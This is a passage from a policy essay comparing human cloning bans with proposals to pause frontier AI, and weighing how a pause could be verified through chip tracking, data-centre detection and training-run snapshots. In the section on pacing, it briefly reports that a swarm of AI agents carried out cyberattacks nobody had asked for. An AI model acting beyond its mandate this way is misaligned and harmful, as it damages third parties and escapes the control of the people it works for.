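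Clonaid's figures were also hard to believe. Boisselier said that ten women had received cloned embryos and that five of the pregnancies had continued. Chinese scientists reported two monkey-cloning experiments in 2018, and in the more successful one, 21 surrogate mothers produced two babies. If women had about the same one-in-ten chance, the probability of at least five successes in ten would be about 0.16 percent. Humans might differ from monkeys, but a small company with no published research is unlikely to have done so much better than specialists did 15 years later.

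The missing DNA test would have been simple. A clone has the same nuclear DNA as the donor, whereas an ordinary child inherits half from each parent. Forensic laboratories typically compare about 20 places where DNA varies between people. Full siblings have about a 40 percent chance of matching completely at each place, so their chance of matching at all 20 is about 0.4²⁰, or one in 90 million. Identical twins also match, but they are normally the same age.

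Someone could fake a match by supplying two samples from one person, so an independent expert would have to collect them. A second check uses mitochondria, structures outside the nucleus that have their own DNA and come from the egg. *Derivation of embryonic stem cells from cloned blastocysts*, a study of marmosets, traced the nuclear DNA of its cells to the donor animal and the mitochondrial DNA to the egg. A human clone made with an unrelated woman's egg would match the person cloned in nuclear DNA but not in mitochondrial DNA. That combination would rule out both a duplicated sample and an identical twin born years later from a frozen embryo.

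But nobody runs such a test without a reason for suspicion. A cloned baby would look like any other, and its resemblance to a parent would seem normal. The procedure needs skilled staff and the kind of microscope that many fertility clinics already own, and it leaves no trace outside the building. Doctors keep medical records confidential, and the family would want to protect the child. A relative who bought a consumer DNA test might discover the cloning decades later. By then no authority could undo the breach, and the clone would be a person with the same rights as everyone else.

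A successful cloning programme would probably be harder to hide than a single pregnancy. At Dolly's success rate it would need more than 400 eggs, and a fertility patient typically produces 10 to 15 in one treatment, so about 30 to 40 women would have to donate. Others would have to carry the pregnancies, many of which would end in miscarriage. Any of these women, or a member of staff, could reveal the programme. This is a good reason to doubt that a clone has been born in secret, but it holds only while the method remains inefficient.

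### Why there are no known cloned children

The declaration explains very little about why there have been no confirmed human clones. It is not binding, and several governments announced at once that they would ignore it. No human clone had been confirmed in the eight years between the announcement of Dolly's birth and the vote, either.

Europe has a binding rule. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any attempt to create a human being with "the same nuclear gene set" as another, living or dead. It took effect in March 2001. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 24 ratifications as of November 2025, the last by Türkiye in 2017. Britain and Germany have not signed. The United States and Japan could have joined but did not, and China isn't a party either, so the protocol cannot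 explain why most of the countries best equipped to clone people have held back.

The protocol did not define "human being", and so avoided the dispute that later defeated the UN treaty. The Netherlands declared when it signed that it understood the term to mean only someone who has been born, which leaves room for research on embryos. But a state can ratify the protocol only if it also ratifies the Council's broader convention on biomedicine, which forbids making embryos for research. Britain, which already punishes what the protocol bans, would therefore have had to end research it permits to join.

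Some countries have gone further than the declaration and made human cloning a crime. Japan banned it in 2000. Britain rushed through a ban in late 2001, with up to ten years in prison, after a court ruled that existing law did not cover embryos made without fertilisation. France made reproductive cloning punishable by up to 30 years in 2004. Such penalties surely deter doctors who have careers to lose. But no human clone has been confirmed in the United States or China, where the law has been weaker. The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning, although some states ban it, and China made implanting a cloned embryo a specific crime only in 2021.

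A determined doctor could also go abroad. In 2009 Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist based in Kentucky, claimed to have transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women outside the United States without achieving a lasting pregnancy. He offered no proof. If he was telling the truth, neither the laws nor the declaration stopped him from trying, and his attempts failed for biological reasons. Even at Dolly's rate of one birth for every 29 embryos transferred, he would have had about a one in three chance of success.

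Professional norms discourage scientists who work openly from attempting reproductive cloning. Researchers' own guidelines forbid it, and anyone who tried it could expect to lose funding, colleagues and access to journals. But norms failed in the closely related case of the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who revealed in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, despite official guidelines and a broad scientific consensus against doing so. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. Gene editing added one injection to ordinary fertility treatment, and the first known attempt produced living children, whereas someone who broke the rules to try cloning would be much less likely to succeed.

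The medical evidence supports the same conclusion. The National Academies' *Animal Reproductive Cloning Data Tables on Reproductive Cloning Efficiency and Defects* cover experiments up to August 2001. In one experiment, scientists made 417 sheep embryos and got 14 live lambs, of which 11 died within about 12 weeks. Newborn clones of several species had defective lungs, hearts or kidneys, and in one cattle experiment some of the cows carrying clones died late in pregnancy. Other groups did better, including a Japanese team that got eight calves from ten transferred embryos, though four of the calves soon died.

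Monkeys are a closer guide to humans, but they proved difficult to clone from body cells. Scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai cloned a long-tailed macaque this way in 2018, and in 2024 they reported that a cloned rhesus macaque had lived for more than two years. To produce the rhesus macaque, they put the inner cells of a cloned embryo into the outer layer of a normally fertilised one. The outer layer forms most of the placenta, which often develops badly in clones. The table compares these experiments with Dolly's.

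| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Live births | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, from adult cells | 29 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Macaques from fetal cells, 2018 | 79 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Macaques from adult cells, 2018 | 181 | 42 | 2 | 0 |
| Rhesus macaque with a replacement placenta, 2024 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The last result looks much better than the others, but the scientists had selected 11 embryos out of 113. One survivor is also too few to estimate the true rate reliably. No ethics committee would approve a fertility treatment in which dozens of women might lose pregnancies for each healthy baby.

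Few people would want such a treatment anyway. Infertile couples can already use in vitro fertilisation or donated eggs and sperm, and someone who hoped to bring back a dead relative would get a baby who shared the relative's genes but lived a different life. Animal breeders have better reasons to clone, because they know what the original animal could do and can accept failed attempts. *The researchers who achieved Chile's first cloned horse* (Castro, 2026) reports on a clone of a polo pony, born that September, and *What's horned, fluffy, and ethically dubious?* (Yeung, 2026) describes Chinese scientists cloning yaks in Tibet.

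The team that cloned the Chilean horse said that cloning humans would not be complicated and that the only obstacle was ethical. Their own record suggests that this understates the technical problem, since the cow they cloned in 2008 died at three months. Dushyanthen (2026), in *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born*, still considers the method inefficient and costly. The ethical and technical obstacles are also connected, because breeders improved animal cloning through repeated attempts, and human cloning can't improve that way as long as laws and professional norms prevent such attempts.

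Nobody is known to have cloned a child, probably mainly because cloning is dangerous and there is little demand for it. National laws and professional norms probably help too, but the declaration and the European protocol seem to have added little. If work on monkeys makes cloning safer, prevention will depend more on laws and norms, which have gaps. Langlois notes that most national bans refer specifically to nuclear transfer and would not cover newer techniques.

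Demand may weaken further before that happens. In September 2025 the Oregon researchers reported putting the nucleus of a skin cell into an emptied human egg, as in cloning, then making the egg discard half of the chromosomes and fertilising it with sperm. About 9 percent of the fertilised eggs developed far enough for a clinic to transfer them, but the embryos had chromosomal abnormalities and the team did not try to start a pregnancy. A child born this way would have two genetic parents, so would not be a clone. If the method becomes safe, it could allow women without working eggs to have genetically related children, which was one of the few medical arguments for reproductive cloning.

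## Proposals to pause frontier AI and what they would halt

The cloning treaty failed because governments could not agree on how much to ban, and proposals to pause AI differ at least as widely. They range in length from a single sentence to a draft treaty that limits training compute, chips and research. Some would stop frontier training immediately, and others only after a sign of danger. No government had adopted any of them by early December 2026, and the plans that AI companies support would slow training without stopping it.

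### Six months, starting immediately

The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter was dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They argued that society had already paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects, and a footnote gave human cloning as one example.

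The letter covered only training, so companies could go on selling GPT-4 and anything weaker. It did not set a compute threshold, so a developer could not be sure before training whether a model would exceed the limit. The pause would have been voluntary, although the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They hoped that developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. But the letter set only a minimum length for the pause and did not require the rules to be finished before it ended.

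No major laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. At least one company spent part of the proposed six months training a model that the letter had asked it not to train. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version had beaten GPT-4 on 30 of 32 standard tests. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the same year. In July seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, but the promise did not limit what they could train.

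Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. He wrote that the models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could not have used the extra months to study how such behaviour goes wrong. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a six-month research break, but some signatories also wanted to give governments time to write rules, work that did not depend on how capable the models were.

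### A prohibition with two conditions

The institute tried a different approach on 22 October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* prints the full text, a single sentence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

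A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that this was a call for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. The ban would still be a moratorium, since it could be lifted once two conditions were met, but it would have no set end date. The important difference is that, without further agreement, the 2023 pause could have ended after six months, whereas the prohibition would continue until both conditions were met. The zero catch limits for whales have lasted forty years on the same principle.

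The statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists have reached a consensus, or how to measure public support. It also gives no test for telling which training run would produce superintelligence, which usually means AI that can outperform people at almost every mental task. A company could keep training larger models and claim that none of them was meant to be superintelligent. The statement's brevity probably helped attract signatures from people who would have disagreed about the details.

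### A draft treaty with numbers

A month later, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft treaty to show what such a prohibition could look like. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much training would produce superintelligence, the draft limits training in general.

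| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

A developer in the middle band would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute before starting, and use only methods from an approved list. The agreement's technical body could order the developer to stop if the model showed worrying behaviour. The body could also exempt work it judged safe, such as training for self-driving cars or medicine.

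Tiers like these go back to 2023, when *Taking control* suggested forbidding development above a "moratorium threshold", regulating it above a lower "danger threshold" and leaving everything else unregulated. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) put a global moratorium into treaty language, borrowing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

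Scher and his colleagues chose an upper limit below what developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. The draft cites the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests as a precedent for a numerical cap, but that limit let weapons designers continue most of their work. The draft also cites a closer precedent, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Unlike that treaty, the draft would let companies keep and run the models they already had.

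The treaty would also control chips. Its unit is the H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that they had declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s can perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second, if they use low-precision arithmetic and run at half their theoretical speed. They would reach the lower threshold in about a week:

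10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

Reaching 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, or two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, but would have to keep the cluster running for years to complete a forbidden one.

Governments would have to update their register of clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. They would also have to accept continuous checks inside the declared facilities, for example by inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use. If the technical body could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

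The draft's most unusual provision restricts research. It would forbid or control work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Nobody could publish or teach the forbidden parts. The nuclear moratorium of 1958 did not restrict research, and Soviet scientists used the pause to prepare their next series of tests.

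The draft includes the research ban because algorithms improve. Scher and his colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that initially took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. Within several more years, ordinary consumer computers might be enough to train such a model. Without the research ban, the agreement would have to keep lowering its thresholds until they covered home computers, which Scher and his colleagues consider both impractical and wrong.

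All states could join, but the agreement's executive council would at first consist only of the United States and China. Each could veto any change. This arrangement would avoid the problem of the comprehensive test ban, which cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, though smaller countries might resent a treaty that gives two rivals so much power over their industries.

The halt has no end date and might last for decades. The draft's authors suggest several conditions for lifting it, including:

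- a research field with years of success at making AI systems pursue the goals people intend
- agreement among experts that these methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse
- a cautious, internationally monitored project to build the technology

The proposal leaves the exact conditions open. Because the council decides by consensus, either China or the United States could keep the thresholds in place even if the other wanted to raise them.

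Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to any country that left or never joined. They would also promise to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop such countries from building superintelligence. The council could also cap annual chip production so that no member could stockpile chips and then withdraw. The 1963 test ban set no such penalties for leaving.

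### Halts that wait for a warning

A government that doubts the danger is unlikely to accept limits like these in advance, but it might accept a treaty that stopped development only if something went wrong. Scholefield, Martin and Barten reviewed earlier proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and recommended a treaty of this kind. A compute threshold would serve as an "initial filter" for choosing which models to examine. Models above it would remain legal, but their developers would have to submit to audits of the models, the company's security and its management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could then halt development if it found the risk unacceptable.

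Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposed something similar for the two main rivals, who would agree beforehand on warning signs and enforceable brakes. She thinks such a pact could work without trust if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

Conditional designs disrupt less at first because they let development continue while the tests find nothing alarming. But they postpone the argument until it is harder to settle, because someone must decide whether a warning sign has appeared when a company or country may be close to a valuable advance. The Geneva negotiators of 1958 never settled a simpler version of this question, which was when an unidentified tremor should trigger an inspection.

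Scher and his colleagues give a second reason not to wait. If a developer has already trained a model that can cause a catastrophe simply by running, a halt to training comes too late. Governments would then also have to control how people use the model, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. They also point out that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. The strength of this objection depends on how good the tests are. A treaty that paused development at an early, easily measured sign would leave more room for error than one that waited for proof of danger.

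### Pacing is not pausing

AI companies adopted the word "pacing" in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. The two reasons Amodei's essay had given were that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

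Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman agreed, saying that AI would keep improving rapidly, but more slowly than it could.

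Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that, for the third step, Amodei ranked four possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next came a promise to test models before release, and then a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He considered a general slowdown, "or even 'pause'", the hardest. Only this last agreement could qualify as an AI pause, and only if governments chose the stronger version.

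By November, Amodei (2026) was more definite, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he believed companies could build it safely. This is hard to reconcile with the global pause that, according to The Straits Times, Anthropic had suggested in June. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that safe development was impossible. This is also a conditional pause, but the developer alone judges whether the condition has been met.

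Amodei also proposed a law with five elements, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit on self-improvement, which would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has started with 14 days, and it has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay does halt frontier training, but a single company chose it and can end it at any time.

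In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) sharply criticised Amodei's offer. He had earlier compared pacing to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought Amodei was offering something closer to 85. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Anthropic's rule would then add at most 12 weeks in total, while the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said would greatly reduce the risk. Both figures are upper limits, because a company could keep using its older models for research while it waited.

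The AI Futures Project, whose Plan A would have the United States and China pause in 2035, now wants to start sooner. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He names the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft as one possible deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without falling behind. This is a true pause and resembles Eisenhower's 1958 offer, which also depended on progress in negotiations, although Eisenhower asked the Soviet Union to stop at the same time.

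### What governments have agreed to

Neither the American nor the Chinese government supports a pause. President Trump initially resisted even a slowdown. On 29 September 2026, he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

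The accord does not prohibit superintelligence or any other kind of model, so its name is misleading to readers of the 2025 statement. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by Transformer, describes three proposals for Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The government could use that power to impose something close to a pause, but the bill does not order one. It is still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

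On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned to service on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an analysis in Lawfare, describes the order as part of a de facto licensing system. The order shows that the United States can halt a deployment quickly. But it was not an AI pause, because it applied to two finished models and left Anthropic free to train others.

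China's position is less clear. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, meant to coordinate rules and spread access to the technology. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that one specialist thought this the strongest language on the subject in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. But *Qiushi* did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take the article as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Chinese companies talk openly about AI that improves itself, and one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

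After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary added that both sides wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. China's brief record of the meeting adds little detail. In September the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help with a conditional agreement, since each side would need to hear about warning signs, but it does not oblige anyone to stop. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to use "the threat of throttling" to obtain a mutual deal.

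### One training run and one release

Suppose that in January 2027 an American company starts to train a model with one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of the compute required is 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 40,000 H100s about three months. That same month, the company offers its subscribers another model that it finished training in December. This second model is more capable than anything on the market but is not superintelligent, and auditors have found nothing alarming in either project. The table shows what would happen if each measure took effect as written on 1 January.

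| Measure | Training run | Release | Is it an AI pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Stopped for at least six months | Allowed | Yes |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Stopped only if it counts as developing superintelligence | Allowed | Yes, but only for superintelligence |
| Draft agreement, 2025 | Stopped, at 300 times the limit | Allowed, on monitored chips | Yes |
| Conditional treaty, 2025 | Allowed unless an audit finds unacceptable risk | Allowed unless an audit leads to a halt | Only once triggered |
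| Lifland's plan, 2026 | Stopped during negotiations with China | Allowed | Yes |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | No |
| White House accord, 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | No |
| Draft SAFE AI Act, 2026 | Allowed unless the government limits capability growth | Allowed unless the government blocks the model | No, but it could lead to one |
| An export-control order like that of June 2026 | Allowed | Stopped until the government lifts the order | No, it halts only deployment |

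Every measure that would certainly stop the training run would still let the company sell the finished model. The June order instead restricted a model's release but let training continue. A government that relied on such orders could therefore keep a model from the public while its developer used it to build a stronger one.

If the company instead uses the finished model only internally, to design a successor, Anthropic's rule would delay that work by two weeks. The draft agreement would forbid it as restricted research, even if the company never started another large training run. The 2023 letter would allow the design work and stop only the training that followed.

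The proposals also differ in whether they would cover a company in Shanghai. The letter addressed every laboratory in the world, and the draft agreement would bind both China and the United States. Lifland's pause would at first apply only to Americans, and so would the SAFE AI Act. The White House accord has no Chinese signatories. As of early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to nothing that would require a Chinese company to delay a training run.

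## How breaches were detected, and whether a breach of an AI pause would be

If the United States and China agreed to stop a training run, each would want to know whether the other had stopped. Governments faced the same problem in every earlier halt, and some activities were much easier to monitor than others.

| Halted activity | Signal of a breach | Who can observe it | Is access to territory or ships needed? | Best-known missed or disputed breach |
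|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Debris, sound, flashes of light | Any government with the right aircraft, sensors or satellites | No | The double flash of 1979 |
| Underground nuclear tests | Seismic waves, sometimes radioactive gas | Every signatory, through the shared network | Not for large tests, but yes for very small ones | The test that the United States says China carried out in 2020 |
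| Commercial whaling | Ships at sea, meat in shops | Other ships and shoppers, though only people on board see the whole catch | Yes, to count whales and identify species | About 180,000 whales that Soviet fleets left unreported under the earlier quotas |
| Antarctic mining | Construction and shipping | Satellites, and inspectors on land | Not for a mine, but yes for the purpose of a survey | Russia's seismic surveys |
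| Human reproductive cloning | Almost none outside the clinic | Patients, staff and relatives | Yes, for DNA samples | Clonaid's unproven claim of 2002 |

Outsiders have usually noticed large physical activities, such as a full-sized nuclear explosion or a factory ship operating at sea. Disputes have mostly been about less visible things, such as the number and species of whales on a ship's deck or the purpose of a seabed survey.

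The easiest halts to police were those whose rules covered things outsiders could observe. Under the 1963 treaty, for example, monitors only had to show that a nuclear explosion had happened somewhere forbidden. When a rule depended on a count or a motive, outsiders needed help from insiders. The Soviet biologists who kept the true catch records provided that help, but decades too late for anyone to respond.

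Data centers that train frontier models would be easy to spot because they are full of chips that use a great deal of electricity and give off heat. But the same chips also run finished models for customers, and the buildings look much the same from outside either way, so it would be hard to tell whether a data center was being used for training during a pause.

### Inspections that reveal too much

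Inspections could help detect breaches, but governments often refuse to allow them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side could use the information to gain a military advantage. If no level of access meets both requirements, the governments will not reach an agreement, even when both would be better off without an arms race.

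Coe and Vaynman express the first requirement as an inequality. Leaving out a small discount for delay, it is:

(p + m × (1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and m is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not succeeded. S is the benefit a cheat would lose if the agreement ended, G is the gain from the new weapon, and k is the value of the resources an attempt uses. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, since the agreement ends if the attempt succeeds and becomes known, or if monitors catch it first. Suppose p is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1. If G is 40, monitors need to catch at least 22 percent of unsuccessful attempts. If G is 100, they need to catch 89 percent.

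These numbers are invented, but they show why AI is a hard case. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage has a very large G, so it will comply only if it is almost certain to be caught. The inequality also assumes that a successful attempt becomes known at once. But a government could keep a secretly trained model to itself, which would make cheating even more tempting.

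The theory fits arms control between the world wars. The naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because the ships took years to build and spies could see them in the dockyards. The same governments failed to limit aircraft. Factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers, so only inspectors could have verified a limit, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how depleted its stocks of war material were. Khrushchev had a similar fear about inspections of suspected nuclear tests.

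Careful procedures can make inspections safer by limiting what they reveal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit almost any missile-related site at any time to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept such visits itself. It later proposed giving inspectors access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the details of the others. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a third party that both sides trust, which would see everything but report only whether a country was complying.

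### Telling a forbidden use from a permitted one

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies cause the most trouble for arms control. They classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Wide use matters because an inspector who looks at a widely used technology will also learn about many other things.

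| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: best prospects for agreement | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, spacecraft since about 1970: almost no agreements |

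A technology can become harder to control by treaty as its uses change. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell what Soviet satellites were for, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no provisions for verification. By the late 1970s the same spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or to sabotage it, and both armies and companies depended on satellites. The superpowers tried and failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons. During the first attempt, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian.

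Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call the "dead zone", along with drones and cyber weapons. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, which no state will want to show a rival. They conclude that governments should limit what states do with AI rather than the technology itself, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

This is a serious objection to controls on military AI, but it applies less directly to a pause. A pause would forbid a large training run whatever its purpose, just as the 1963 treaty forbade peaceful explosions, so inspectors would not need to tell a military model from a civilian one. They would need to tell training from other uses of the same chips and estimate the size of the run. Vaynman and Volpe also left enabling technologies such as microprocessors out of their study, so their prediction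 about AI goes beyond the cases they tested. Inspections could still reveal too much, because an inspector in a large data centre might learn about a company's most valuable models, its customers' data and perhaps the work of an intelligence agency.

### What outsiders can see

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this makes it feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre. If tracking failed, governments could still stop production by closing only a handful of factories.

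Chips already sold are harder to account for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. A determined search could probably identify the owners of much of the remainder, but they expect that roughly a million chips would still be missing. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. A public catalogue of the largest data centres covers only about 15 percent of the total.

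Satellites can find large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for a building of its size. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the only four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

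Electricity records have the same weakness. By one estimate, which probably misses some, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power needed for about 100 H100s. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use large amounts of power around the clock, so a steady load alone is weak evidence of a breach.

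These limits matter less for the largest projects. *Trends in AI* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the largest known data centre has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so other governments would have ample warning of a new one, much as the naval powers had of a new battleship.

Insiders could also reveal a breach, since a hidden project needs engineers and researchers, and any of them might report it. Five of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protections for whistleblowers, and two include monitoring where AI researchers work. In *The Closing Window*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) argues that few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited these people for a secret programme.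 But a small site employs fewer people who could report it, and the Soviet whaling fraud shows that insiders can stay silent for a long time when speaking out is dangerous.

### What a known data centre is computing

A forbidden run might not need a hidden site. At an ordinary training speed, the largest known data centre could perform 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, in about half an hour. A real run would use that many chips less efficiently, but it might still take less than a day. The building is as conspicuous as a battleship, but its operator can switch from permitted to forbidden work with no change visible to satellites, and even faster than an aircraft factory could switch to bombers.

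Much of the work on this problem builds on a proposal by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which would work as follows:

1. Each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights (the model's parameters) in its memory.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
3. Inspectors later retrieve some of the snapshots and compare them with the developer's records, for example by repeating part of the training.
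4. Governments monitor chip sales so that nobody can build up a large stock outside the system.

Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of snapshots. If one in a hundred snapshots came from an undeclared run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The scheme would not apply to consumer devices, and Shavit designed it to keep developers' models and data confidential.

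Later proposals add more ways to watch the chips. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the parties could restrict how fast chips exchange data. Slow connections between groups of chips would hinder training more than ordinary use, because chips that train a large model together must constantly share updates, while a small group can run a finished model by itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors install cameras to check that nobody swaps the chips or changes those connections. It also proposes that the key companies in the supply chain register their production sites with a central verifier.

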